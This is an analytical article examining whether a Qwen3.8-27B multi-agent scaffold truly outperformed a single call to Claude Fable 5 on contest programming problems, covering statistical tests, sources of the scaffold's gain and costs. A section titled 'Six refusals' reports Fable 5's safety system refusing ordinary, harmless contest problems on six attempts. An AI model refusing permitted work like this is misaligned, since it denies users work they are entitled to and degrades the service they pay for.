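The Qwen3.8-27B team beat Fable 5 in the sense that it scored higher, both on the full 100 problems and on the first ten. Most readers will take "beat" to mean also that the team would probably score higher again on similar problems, or that it is the better system when both get the same chances. But its lead on the 100 problems is small enough to be luck, and the ten-problem result is weaker evidence than it looks. When both models get a single call, Fable 5 is far ahead.

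### The score on 100 problems

Over five passes, the Qwen3.8-27B team scored 92.4% and Fable 5 scored 90.4%. That is 462 solved attempts against 452, out of 500 each. Gao and colleagues compared all five of their main teams with Fable 5's single call:

| Team | Lead over Fable 5, in points | Lower bound on the lead | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +2.6 | -0.1 | 0.56 |
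| Qwen3.8-27B | +2.0 | -0.8 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | -1.3 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | -2.4 | -5.8 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | -9.2 | -13.4 | 0.0013 |

A *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two systems were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Only the GPT-5.6-Luna team differed significantly from Fable 5, and it did worse.

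In the August version of the paper, the Qwen3.8-27B team scored 86.4, behind Fable 5's 87.4. Both versions give the same counts of calls and cut-off responses, so the runs were almost certainly the same and only the grading changed. The word "match" in the title of Gao and colleagues' code repository probably dates from August. It slightly overstated the team's result then, but it fits the September figures better than the "beat" in the November headlines.

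### Two kinds of luck

The team's five passes may have gone unusually well by luck. The 100 problems may also happen to suit the team, in which case another 100 hard problems would give a different result.

Gao and colleagues report scores of 92.4 ± 2.3 for the team and 90.4 ± 1.4 for Fable 5. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from how much the five pass scores varied, so they cover only random variation between passes. Their overlap doesn't settle whether the difference is real. Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, gives a p-value of about 0.08 when applied to the variation that these intervals imply. So the team would probably outscore Fable 5 again on the same 100 problems, though the evidence falls a little short of the usual threshold of 0.05.

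The more interesting question is whether the team is better at hard contest problems in general. For this, Gao and colleagues used a *paired sign-flip test*, which compares the two systems problem by problem:

1. For each problem, take the share of passes in which the team solved it and subtract Fable 5's share. If the team solved it five times out of five and Fable 5 three times, the difference is +0.4.
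2. Average the differences over the 100 problems. The result is 0.02, or two percentage points.
3. Suppose that the two systems are equally good. The results on any problem could then just as easily have been the other way round, with -0.4 in place of +0.4.
4. Flip a coin for each problem to decide whether to reverse its sign, and calculate the new average. A computer does this 200,000 times.
5. Count how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the real one. That share is the p-value.

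If the systems did equally well on a problem, the difference in their scores is zero and flipping its sign changes nothing, so the result depends only on the problems where one system did better.

Gao and colleagues then corrected for making five comparisons. If all the systems were equally good, five independent tests would have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The *Holm correction* guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by five, the next by four, and so on. If a corrected value would be lower than the one before it, the correction raises it to match, which is why three teams in the table share the value 0.88.

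The Qwen3.8-27B team's lead would have been far from significant even if Gao and colleagues had planned to test only this team and so needed no correction. The GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next teams have the two smallest p-values, so the corrected value of 0.88 must be the third smallest multiplied by three. The uncorrected p-value for the Qwen3.8-27B team is therefore at least 0.29.

This doesn't mean that the two systems are equally good. The lower bound in the table is the largest deficit consistent with the data at 95% confidence, which is 0.8 points for the Qwen3.8-27B team. The usual two-sided 95% interval, calculated from that bound, runs from about 1.3 points behind Fable 5 to 5.3 points ahead. The team could be clearly better or very slightly worse, but it is unlikely to be much worse. If a deficit of one point counts as a match, there is fairly good evidence that the team matches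 a single call to Fable 5.

A test with more problems could show whether the team beat Fable 5. If results varied as much between problems as they did here, an observed two-point lead would be statistically significant with about 270 problems, but a tester would need about 550 for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point lead. Repeating the same 100 problems would help less, because roughly two-thirds of the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems and the rest from random variation between passes.

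### Ten problems are not fifty

On the first ten problems, the gap is much wider, with the team scoring 9.6 and Fable 5 scoring 8.0. If each system made fifty attempts, the team solved 48 and Fable 5 solved 40. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such counts, then gives a p-value of about 0.03. Taken at face value, the result on these ten problems is stronger evidence for the team than the result on the larger set.

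But Fisher's test treats the fifty attempts as independent, and five attempts at the same problem aren't. A model that tends to miss the idea a problem depends on will probably fail most of its attempts at that problem. In the 100-problem runs, for example, nine of Fable 5's 500 attempts ended without a program, and all nine were on just four problems.

The sign-flip test avoids this mistake because it counts problems. Fable 5's ten failures could have come from as few as two problems, each failed five times. If the whole gap lies in those two, there are four ways to keep or reverse the signs of their differences. Two of the four, reversing neither and reversing both, give an average as far from zero as the real one, so the p-value is 0.5, which is no evidence of a real gap.

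Each further problem that favors the team halves the lowest possible p-value:

| Problems that favor the team, with none against it | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.03 |

At least six of the ten problems would have to favor the team for the result to be significant. If Fable 5's total of 8.0 came from forty successes in fifty attempts, the ten failures could be spread over all ten problems, but the total isn't enough to tell how they were spread. Fable 5 could also have scored 8.0 by solving eight problems in a single pass, which would be weaker evidence that the team beat it.

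Memdoor's makers probably took the 9.6 and the 8.0 from the published GVS5H runs. If so, Fable 5 did make five passes, anyone can look up its result on each problem, and the two tests overlap. Over the full 100 problems, the team succeeded in ten more attempts than Fable 5, and eight of those ten came from the first ten problems. On the other ninety, the team succeeded in 414 of 450 attempts (92.0%) and Fable 5 in 412 (91.6%). This assumes that Memdoor's makers used the same corrected grading as the September paper. The ten-problem result would then be the part of the original data that contains most of the team's lead, not a second piece of evidence for it.

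Blanco reports 9.8 for Memdoor's own workflow, one solved attempt above the 9.6. This supports the method, because a second group, using a different host for the model, found that Qwen3.8-27B with a scaffold solves nearly all of these ten problems. It doesn't show how Fable 5 would compare on other problems.

### One call against a scaffold

A lead on a thousand problems still wouldn't show that the team is the better system under equal conditions, because Fable 5 had far fewer chances to get each problem right:

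| | Qwen3.8-27B team | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per attempt | about 6.5 on average | 1 |
| Tokens written per attempt | about 186,000 | about 12,000 |
| Public tests | run for 73 of the 100 problems | not run |
| Chance to repair a program | yes, within ten rounds | none |
| Reasoning | on, limited only by the token cap | on, at "high" effort |

Gao and colleagues ran Fable 5 at "high", the default effort setting on Anthropic's service, which has two settings above it. Fable 5 used less than a tenth of its token cap on average, so it had room to reason for longer. More effort might have raised its score, but they didn't test this. They sent Qwen3.8-27B no effort setting, which left its reasoning limited only by the token cap. Providers offer different controls, so an exact match was impossible, but a run of Fable 5 at its highest setting would have shown whether the default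 lowered its score.

The public tests may matter more. Human contestants routinely run their programs on the sample inputs before submitting them. The team's scaffold did this too, but Fable 5 couldn't. Some of Fable 5's 48 failed programs may also fail a public test, and a second call could have repaired them. Its programs are among the published outputs, so anyone could count how many fail by running them on the public tests, without making new calls to Fable 5.

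In the paper's one comparison without scaffolds, with a single call to each model, Fable 5 beat the smaller Qwen3.8-27B by 23.6 points while writing about a sixth as many tokens. This is the closest the published data comes to a comparison on equal terms.

Gao and colleagues didn't run Fable 5 with the scaffold, and they acknowledge in the August version that they don't know how it would affect that model. They estimate that the scaffold roughly triples the cost, so five passes with Fable 5 would have cost about $900. That isn't prohibitive for a result so important to the comparison.

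Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether spending more on a scaffold gives better solutions, and whether it is better value than moving to a larger model. They did not aim to give every system the same number of tokens. Someone with a fixed budget and many contest problems has to choose between the scaffold and the larger model, and doesn't care whether the two are alike in other respects. For that person, a team that matches one call to Fable 5 is a real alternative.

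This is a good reason to compare these two options, but it doesn't support a general claim that the team is better than Fable 5. A buyer can also put a scaffold around Fable 5, raise its effort setting, or give it a second try when its program fails the sample tests. Second tries would add little to the bill, since most of Fable 5's first attempts are correct.

### Six refusals

Anthropic's service refused to answer in six of Fable 5's 500 attempts. These were safety refusals, meant to block dangerous requests, but the problems were ordinary contest problems unrelated to security or biology. The refusals involved three problems, each attempted five times. The service refused the first problem three times, the second twice and the third once. It answered all three on the other attempts, so the refusals were partly a matter of chance.

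Gao and colleagues counted all six refusals as failures. They could have sent the refused problems to a different model, but the "Fable 5" score would then have included another model's work. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for measuring what a customer gets from one call, but it is less suitable for measuring programming ability, because the refusals had nothing to do with whether Fable 5 could solve the problems.

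If Fable 5 had solved all six, it would have scored 91.6, and the team's lead would have shrunk from 2.0 points to 0.8. Gao and colleagues also scored each system on only the attempts that produced code. On this measure, Fable 5 scores 92.1 and the team still scores 92.4. This slightly overstates Fable 5's performance, because it also excludes three genuine failures in which the model used its whole token cap on one problem, arc191_d, without giving an answer.

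Refusals could distort a ten-problem test much more. If Memdoor's ten problems included the one with three refusals, that problem alone lowered Fable 5's score by 0.6 points, out of a gap of 1.6 points between the two scores.

### A frontier model with the scaffold

Gao and colleagues did try the scaffold on Opus 5, another of Anthropic's leading models. Its score rose from 88 in a single call to 95 with the scaffold, the highest in the paper and 2.6 points above the Qwen3.8-27B team's. Opus 5 used the original version of the scaffold, which had no verifier and allowed only four rounds.

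One of the problems it gained was abc388_e, where the program has to pair up as many objects as possible, with the smaller in each pair at most half the size of the larger. In a single call, Opus 5 wrote a program that counted 225 pairs in a case where the maximum was 220. Under the scaffold, the notes first explained why it is enough to match the smallest objects, in order, with the same number of the largest. One worker then wrote a program based on that argument, and another made it more robust. The single call had produced a complete program, so here the scaffold corrected a mistake rather than just completing a response that had run out of tokens.

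The evidence for Opus 5 is weaker than for the Qwen3.8-27B team because Gao and colleagues made only one pass with the scaffold and one without it. In the August version, Opus 5 scored 85 without the scaffold and 91 with it, gaining seven problems and losing one. A sign-flip test on those eight problems gives a p-value of 0.07. Gao and colleagues accessed Opus 5 through OpenRouter, which added more variation, and they say the August gain needs repeating.

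Not every strong model gains from a scaffold, either. Kimi-K3 fell from 83 to 82 in the August figures, also with reasoning on and one pass each. But all five models that Gao and colleagues tested over five passes on the newer scaffold scored higher with it. The smallest gain was 3.6 points, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose single-call score of 88.4 was the closest to Fable 5's. If Fable 5 gained as much, it would score 94.0 and be ahead of the Qwen3.8-27B team again.

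## Where the gain comes from

The firmest result in the GVS5H paper is the comparison of Qwen3.8-27B with itself. On the same 100 problems and under the same token cap, the model scored 66.8% in single calls and 92.4% with the scaffold. Differences in training data can't explain this 25.6-point gain, which is more than ten times the five-agent team's lead over Fable 5.

Gao and colleagues also compared the 500 attempts on each side one by one. The team solved 134 that the single call failed, and the single call solved 6 that the team failed. If the difference were due to chance alone, the two counts would be close. The sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.000025 after correction for multiple comparisons.

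The scaffold mostly turned wrong programs into right ones. In 106 of those 134 attempts, the single call had produced a program that failed the hidden tests, and in the other 28 it had produced no program.

The scaffold makes the model write plans and notes, divides the work into separate calls, runs the public tests and spends more tokens. Gao and colleagues never switched these off one at a time, so their results don't establish exactly how much each contributes to the 25.6-point gain, but they contain enough other evidence for a rough estimate.

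### Reasoning that runs on

Qwen3.8-27B often doesn't stop reasoning in time. Of its 500 single calls, 150 reached the cap of 128,000 tokens, compared with 3 of Fable 5's. Thirty-five of Qwen's calls ended without a program. The team solved the problem in 28 of those 35 cases, which accounts for 5.6 of the 25.6 points gained.

The single calls originally had a cap of 250,000 tokens. To score them at the lower cap, Gao and colleagues cut each stored response to its first 128,000 tokens and graded that. This should give the same result as a real run at 128,000, because the cap isn't part of the model's input and can't affect what it writes before the cutoff. With the full 250,000 tokens, the single call scored 70.0, only 3.2 points more than at 128,000.

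Of the 150 calls that reached 128,000 tokens, 124 were not close to finishing and went on to reach 250,000. Eight calls became unstable and used all 250,000 tokens without producing any code. On abc399_e, the model repeated one short remark, about pairing up the letters of a five-letter alphabet, 7,743 times.

Runaway reasoning may still matter even though raising the cap gave only a small gain, because a higher cap helps only calls that would soon have finished. A call that is going in circles has to be stopped and its useful work saved. The scaffold does this by giving each call a limited task and keeping the results in files. Only about 3% of the team's calls reached the cap, compared with 30% of the single calls.

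The 35 calls without a program may also understate the problem. If the cap cuts a response off during the reasoning, there is no final answer, so the grading script looks for code in the reasoning. At least 115 of the 150 cut-off calls yielded a program, and many of these were probably drafts recovered in this way. Gao and colleagues write that most cut-off responses contained a complete solution, which the model then kept re-checking. They don't say how many of the 115 or so programs were correct, but the responses are public, so anyone could count. If most were correct, cut-offs explain little beyond the 5.6 points, but if most were wrong, cut-offs could explain most of the gain.

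### Plans and notes

Gao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to breaking problems into parts and to notes that persist from one call to the next. As evidence, they give one transcript for each model, in which the single call failed and the scaffold succeeded.

One of these involves GPT-5.6-Luna and abc397_e, a problem about dividing a branching network into paths. In a single call, the model wrote a program that kept a set of unfinished path lengths for each branch, and never got it to work. Under the scaffold, the brainstorm first established that no point can have more than two unfinished paths. A worker then needed only 2,166 characters of code, about half as many as in the failed program.

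GPT-5.6-Terra's transcript is similar. In its single call on problem 3688, the model wrote 4,615 characters to build an elaborate data structure and got it wrong. The scaffold's plan identified the difficulty at the start: the program had to store its information in compressed form. After nine calls, the team had a correct program of 1,860 characters that used one standard structure.

These examples show how a written plan could help but not how often it does, because Gao and colleagues chose them from the scaffold's successes. Good plans may also precede many failures. Results varied even on these problems, and in only two of five passes GPT-5.6-Luna's team succeeded where the single call failed. A single call can also produce the same idea without writing it to a file, as Qwen3.8-27B's did on abc397_g.

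There is better evidence that a correct plan helps. In *MAS-Algorithm*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a five-agent workflow for contest programming and replaced its parts one at a time with idealized versions. Using Qwen3-Coder-30B, the workflow solved 38.9% of their problems with its normal plans and 66.6% with plans distilled from correct solutions, the largest improvement from any replacement. But Qwen3.8-27B has to come up with its own plans, and this result doesn't measure how often a model can produce a correct one.

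Kimi-K3, a model with about 2.8 trillion parameters, gives a more direct indication because Gao and colleagues ran it with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning off, it writes code almost immediately. In that mode, the original scaffold raised its score from 33.4 to 65.0 over five passes with a 16,000-token cap, and from 33 to 76 in a single pass with a 128,000-token cap. Cut-offs can't account for much of the second gain, since 96 of the 100 single calls had already produced a program.

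With reasoning on, Kimi-K3 scored 86 both with and without the scaffold. So the scaffold's planning steps seem to replace some of the reasoning the model would otherwise do, and to add little when it reasons anyway. Qwen3.8-27B ran with reasoning on and reasoned at length, so it probably didn't lack a planning stage. The notes may instead have helped it by preserving a good idea before its reasoning went wrong.

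### Feedback from the public tests

The verifier could run on only 73 of the 100 problems. If test feedback causes most of the gain, the gain should be much larger on those 73 than on the other 27. Gao and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, but the published outputs contain the scores needed to compare them.

The 27 problems follow LeetCode's format and most of the other 73 come from AtCoder, so the two groups may differ in difficulty. If the single call already solves most of the LeetCode problems, the scaffold has little left to gain there. The original scaffold had no verifier for any problem, so its results can help check for this. If models also gained more on the 73 with that scaffold, the difference would probably come from the problems and not from the tests.

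A more direct method would be to read the team's logs for the 134 attempts that only the team solved, and count how often a worker repaired a program that had failed a public test. This could have happened often, because the team made 735 calls beyond the five that each attempt needs when it goes smoothly, enough for about 370 extra rounds.

Test feedback isn't necessary for a gain, since the original scaffold raised scores without it. With reasoning on, MiniMax-M3 rose from 62 to 69, although it produced almost the same number of programs, and Opus 5 also gained seven points. Both results come from single passes, so chance could account for part of each gain. With reasoning off, over five passes, Kimi-K3 gained 31.6 points, MiniMax-M3 gained 11.0 and the small Qwen3.5-9B gained 7.6.

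Other systems suggest that testing can still contribute a lot. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of four agents that plan a program, write it, generate extra tests and search for inputs that break it. Even before any training on past problems, the loop raised GPT-5.4's score from 40.0% to 67.7% on 165 contest problems, close to the gain in the GVS5H paper. But the loop also adds planning and more model calls, so here too the gain can't be credited to testing alone. On a harder set of problems, the untrained loop raised a Qwen3.6 model's score only from 9.5% to 12.0%.

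Public examples are also a weaker check than the tests that Li and colleagues generate. In Xu and colleagues' workflow, scores rose over three rounds of feedback from sample tests, then dropped when the programs were run on the full set of tests. Many programs that passed the samples were still wrong. The GVS5H verifier relies on the same kind of samples.

### More computation

The team generated 18.6 million output tokens per pass over the 100 problems, compared with 7.4 million for the single calls. Some of the gain could therefore come from generating 2.5 times as many tokens, regardless of how the scaffold uses them.

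Gains reported for teams of agents often disappear when the single model is also allowed several attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies that compared teams with single models. It found 123 comparisons in which the team beat a single answer from the model and the study also reported the model's results with several independent samples. In 53 of them, the team's gain disappeared when it was measured against those samples.

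Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes crediting a gain to coordination only if the comparison system had at least as many resources, including tokens, samples and access to outside tests. The GVS5H single call had less of all three. By this standard, the 25.6-point gain can be credited to the scaffold as a whole but not specifically to coordination between calls. Gao and colleagues say they did not attempt an equal-token comparison.

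The run with the higher cap is a partial substitute. Judging by its price, it used about 10.6 million tokens per pass, 42% more than the run with the lower cap, and scored 3.2 points higher. Letting a single call reason for longer is evidently a poor way to use extra tokens with this model.

A stronger baseline would be to call Qwen3.8-27B two or three times independently on each problem, run the programs on the public tests and submit one that passes. An average of 2.5 calls per problem would use about as many tokens as the team. Gao and colleagues published five single-call responses to each problem, so anyone could simulate this baseline without calling the model again.

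A simple calculation gives the most that this baseline could be expected to score. Suppose that every call has a 66.8% chance of success, whatever the problem, and that the tester always recognizes a correct program. The chance that at least one call succeeds is then:

- with two calls, 1 − 0.332² = 89.0%
- with three calls, 1 − 0.332³ = 96.3%

Using two calls on half the problems and three on the rest would give 92.7%, close to the team's 92.4%. The real score would be lower, because failures cluster on hard problems. For example, the single call failed abc397_g in all five passes, so a second or third try would probably not have helped. Some wrong programs would also pass the public tests, and the GVS5H verifier can't run those tests on 27 problems.

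So two or three independent attempts per problem would probably do worse than the team. But a more careful tester could stop working on a problem as soon as a program passed and save the remaining tokens for harder ones. That might bring the score closer to the team's, and it would be the best baseline for testing whether the manager, the notes and the division into tasks are worth having.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

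Other researchers have compared teams and single agents on equal budgets, with mixed results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested four models and five team designs on questions that require connecting several facts, with budgets from 100 to 10,000 reasoning tokens. The single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while the team had to divide it.

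The design most like GVS5H was "Sequential", in which a planner splits the question into steps, workers carry out the steps in order and pass messages forward, and a last call writes the answer. These are the average scores across all the models and questions:

| Reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
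| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

The teams outscored the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, the best team design had almost caught up, but Sequential was still about four points behind the single agent.

Tran and Kiela explain this with the *data processing inequality* from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the single agent's full context, and M a message that an agent writes from C. Then I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I measures how much information one variable gives about another. Like a summary of a text, the message can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

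The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context, which real models don't. Tran and Kiela therefore also tested what happens when random text replaces some of the context. The single agent still did better when they replaced 30%, but the Sequential team did clearly better when they replaced 70%.

This exception may apply to Qwen3.8-27B. After 100,000 tokens of re-checking special cases, a call's context contains a lot of distracting text, all written by the model itself, whereas a fresh call starts with a page or two of notes. The verifier is another difference, because a test result adds information that was not in the original context. So the study doesn't contradict the GVS5H result, but it is a good reason not to assume that dividing up a problem helps in itself.

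*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that agents carry out through text commands. When the team and the single agent made the same number of model calls, the team did 1.5 percentage points better (p = 0.80). Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only tied with the single agent.

The best evidence that communication helps comes from longer tasks. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) ran identical agents at the same time and let them share their findings in a common log. They compared each team with the best result from the same number of independent agents. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, five communicating agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.0% of games, while the best of five independent agents solved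 2.2%. Matching the team took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has two stages. One agent needs one hour for the first stage and five for the second, and another needs four hours and then two, so each would take six hours alone. If they share their progress, both can start the second stage after one hour, and the second agent finishes it two hours later, for a total of three hours. In general, let X<sub>ij</sub> be the time agent i needs for stage j. Independent agents finish after min<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> X<sub>ij</sub>, while a team that shares progress finishes after Σ<sub>j</sub> min<sub>i</sub> X<sub>ij</sub>, which is never longer.

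This works only if the agents can tell which partial results are worth building on and have enough computation to explore. When Park and colleagues gave each of the five agents a fifth of the usual budget on two of the games, the team did worse than a single agent with the same total budget. Communicating also didn't help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where agents often can't check their progress reliably. Two communicating agents solved 60.7% of the tasks, compared with 62.4% for two independent agents.

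GVS5H only partly meets these conditions. Its calls have generous token limits, but the public tests indicate progress only roughly, and on 27 problems not at all. Its workers also take turns, so the team can't pick the best of several approaches developed in parallel.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B itself on 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. Each agent had 12 hours, its own tools and a scoring program it could call at any time. On eight of the tasks, a team of ten agents that shared a forum did better on average than the best of ten independent agents. Ten such teams beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks.

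Those teams had no manager. Wang and colleagues also tried teams in which a manager agent assigned all the work and the other agents communicated only through it. On the three tasks they report, these teams did worse than both the forum teams and the independent agents. The workers had to wait for the manager, and findings reached other workers only if the manager passed them on. These problems are less serious in GVS5H, where only one call runs at a time and every worker sees the shared notes. The results show that Qwen3.8-27B can benefit from communication at an equal budget, but they don't support the idea that a team's effectiveness comes from having a manager.

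### Gains and losses across models

Five models ran on the newer scaffold, and they gained very different amounts. Some of that is because a model with a high single-call score has fewer failures to correct. The table therefore also gives each gain as a share of the points the single call missed:

| Model | Single call | Gain | Share of missed points recovered | Single calls cut off | Tokens, team relative to single call |
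|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4 | +3.6 | 31% | 2% | 4.4 times |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70.4 | +10.8 | 36% | 0% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80.8 | +7.2 | 38% | 0% | 2.9 times |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2 | +8.8 | 56% | 10% | 2.0 times |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8 | +25.6 | 77% | 30% | 2.5 times |

The scaffold recovered about a third of the missed points for the three models that rarely or never reached the cap, and much more for the two Qwen models, which often reached it. Extra tokens don't explain this pattern, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the largest increase in tokens and the smallest gain.

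The models without runaway reasoning recovered only about a third of their missed points. At that rate, Qwen3.8-27B would have gained 10 to 12 points, a rough estimate of what planning, test feedback and extra computation contributed together. The other 13 to 15 points would then come from keeping the model's reasoning under control, far more than the 5.6 points from calls that produced no program. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two with many cut-offs are both from Alibaba, so they may have something else in common. But controlling runaway reasoning is probably the best explanation for why Qwen3.8-27B gained so much more than the others.

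It also fits the results better than model size does. Gao and colleagues suggest that smaller models have more to gain, which is roughly true of the runs with reasoning on. But with reasoning off, the much larger Kimi-K3 gained about four times as much as Qwen3.5-9B.

Qwen3.6-35B is the clearest case of a model that benefits only from better control of its reasoning. With reasoning on, the original scaffold raised its score from 26 to 44 because the number of attempts that produced a program doubled from 34 to 68, even though the share of those programs that were correct fell from 76% to 65%. With reasoning off, far fewer attempts ended without a program. The scaffold then lowered the score from 35 to 27 in a single pass with the 128,000-token cap and barely changed it over five passes with the smaller cap, from 28.2 to 27.4.

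Gao and colleagues traced one of these losses, on LeetCode-style problem 3765. In a single call, Qwen3.6-35B wrote a correct program with an optimization that made it fast enough. In the scaffold's brainstorm, the model found the same optimization but rejected it as too error-prone and recommended a slower method. A worker then followed that plan and introduced a bug.

Here the notes did harm by passing a bad decision to a worker that might have chosen correctly without them. The newer scaffold's verifier would not have prevented this, since it can't run on LeetCode-style problems. Even if it could, the small public examples might not have shown that the method was too slow. Gao and colleagues suggest testing each program against a larger, generated set of tests before accepting it. Such losses were rare for Qwen3.8-27B. The single call succeeded and the team failed in only 6 of 500 attempts.

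## What the team costs

At the prices that Gao and colleagues use, the Qwen3.8-27B team costs about a fifth less than Fable 5 on the same 100 problems. Output tokens from Qwen3.8-27B cost about a twentieth as much as those from Fable 5 ($2.55 per million compared with $50), but the team writes more than 15 times as many.

### One pass over 100 problems

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. The bill for one pass is the number of tokens of each kind times its price:

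| | Qwen3.8-27B team | Claude Fable 5, single call |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.505 million × $0.213 = $0.32 | 0.090 million × $10 = $0.90 |
| Output | 18.628 million × $2.55 = $47.50 | 1.204 million × $50 = $60.21 |
| Cost per pass | $47.82 | $61.11 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.48 | $0.61 |
| Cost per solved problem | $0.52 | $0.68 |

The team saves $13.29 per pass, or 22%. These figures leave out the discount that many providers give on recently processed input. The discount would hardly matter here, because the team's entire input costs 32 cents.

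The saving also depends on the problems. In the August version of the paper, which assumed a higher price for Qwen3.8-27B, the team saved $9.36 per pass. That saving was consistent from one pass to the next (p = 0.005) but varied so much between problems that it could have been due to a lucky choice of problems (p = 0.20). The saving is larger at the September price, which should lower the second p-value to between 0.05 and 0.07.

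### The price depends on the host

Many companies host Qwen3.8-27B and set their own prices. Gao and colleagues used $2.75 per million output tokens in August and $2.55 in September. This drop and a lower input price cut the team's bill by about $4 per pass, with no change in the runs. They calculate that the team's advantage over Fable 5 disappears at 1.28 times the September price, or $3.26 per million output tokens, and they consider the price a larger uncertainty than any p-value in the comparison.

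Some hosts charge almost that much. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, lists $3.20. Doubleword, a smaller host, charges $3.00 for immediate responses but half as much for batches that it returns within 24 hours. The September listing on OpenRouter ranged from $1.05, after a 65% discount, to $3.20. At these prices, the same tokens would cost:

| Host or service | Price per million tokens, input / output | Team's cost per pass | Saving over Fable 5 |
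|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted host on OpenRouter | $0.175 / $1.05 | $19.82 | 68% |
| Doubleword, 24-hour batch | $0.25 / $1.50 | $28.32 | 54% |
| Fastest host on OpenRouter | $0.99 / $1.49 | $29.25 | 52% |
| Price in the GVS5H paper | $0.213 / $2.55 | $47.82 | 22% |
| Doubleword, immediate | $0.45 / $3.00 | $56.56 | 7% |
| Cloudflare | $0.45 / $3.20 | $60.29 | 1% |

A buyer who compares prices could therefore save much more than a fifth. But Gao and colleagues measured the team's 92.4% score on their own servers, and the team might not match it on the $19.82 host.

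Batch pricing also suits the team poorly because its calls run one after another. An attempt takes about 6.5 calls, so it could last almost a week if every call used its full 24 hours. Fable 5 makes a single call, which needs only one batch. Anthropic has sold batch processing at half price for earlier models. With the same discount, a Fable 5 pass would cost about $31, close to the team's $28.

Making the model reason less could also cut the team's bill. Cloudflare offers three reasoning levels for Qwen3.8-27B and uses the highest by default. Gao and colleagues didn't set a level, so their results don't show how many tokens a lower one would save or how much it would reduce accuracy.

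Fable 5 is also no longer the obvious price comparison, because its successor, Fable 5.1, did the same tasks for about half the money in the Ruby on Rails test. If Fable 5.1 saved as much on contest problems, a pass would cost about $31, and the Qwen3.8-27B team would cost more at the paper's price. We can't tell from the price list alone whether Fable 5.2, the current model, would also be cheaper than the team, because the bill depends just as much on how many tokens the model writes.

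### "A Fifth the Price"

The team of five Qwen3.8-27B models costs almost four-fifths as much as Fable 5. In the title of their code repository, Gao and colleagues promise coding at Fable 5's level for "a Fifth the Price - or on a Single GPU". (A GPU is a graphics card or similar chip, usually used to run language models.) Because the title starts with the five Qwen3.8-27B models, it is easy to read both halves of the slogan as describing them. The team also saves about a fifth of Fable 5's price, which is easy to confuse with costing a fifth.

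The "or" joins claims about two different systems. GPT-5.6-Terra with the scaffold costs a fifth as much, at $11.71 per pass, and scores 88.0. Qwen3.8-27B is the one that can run on a single GPU. Terra is a closed OpenAI model, so nobody can run it on their own GPU. The August abstract makes the same two claims but makes the distinction clear by giving a price for each system.

These are the costs and scores of the main alternatives, from cheapest to most expensive:

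| System | Cost per pass | Score | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, single call | $0.41 | 70.4 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna team | $1.50 | 81.2 | $0.02 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, single call | $3.41 | 80.8 | $0.04 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next team | $5.76 | 93.0 | $0.06 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra team | $11.71 | 88.0 | $0.13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, single call | $18.95 | 66.8 | $0.28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B team | $47.82 | 92.4 | $0.52 |
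| Claude Fable 5, single call | $61.11 | 90.4 | $0.68 |

The Qwen3.8-Flash-Next team has the highest score in the table. It costs less than a tenth as much as Fable 5 and about an eighth as much as the Qwen3.8-27B team. Someone who pays by the token and wants to solve problems like these has little reason to choose either of the other two.

Qwen3.8-27B is expensive here because of its long reasoning. GPT-5.6-Luna scored higher in single calls at about a fiftieth of the cost. Luna's output price is roughly half that of Qwen3.8-27B, but most of the difference in cost comes from length. Luna wrote 330,000 tokens per pass, compared with 7.4 million for Qwen3.8-27B.

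Cost per solved problem can be misleading when systems solve different numbers of problems. Luna's single call looks by far the cheapest by this measure, but it misses about 30 problems out of 100. For someone who needs those problems solved, the cost of each *additional* solution is more useful. The scaffold adds $1.09 to Luna's bill and solves 10.8 more problems, at about 10 cents each. With Qwen3.8-27B, it adds $28.87 and solves 25.6 more, at $1.13 each.

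### What Memdoor's makers paid

The best-known cost from the November reports is $0.39, the median for one attempt in Memdoor's test. The fifty attempts cost $35.79 in total, according to Blanco, so the mean was about $0.72. The cheaper half cost at most about $0.39 each, or roughly $10 in total, so the other half must have averaged more than $1, which raised the mean.

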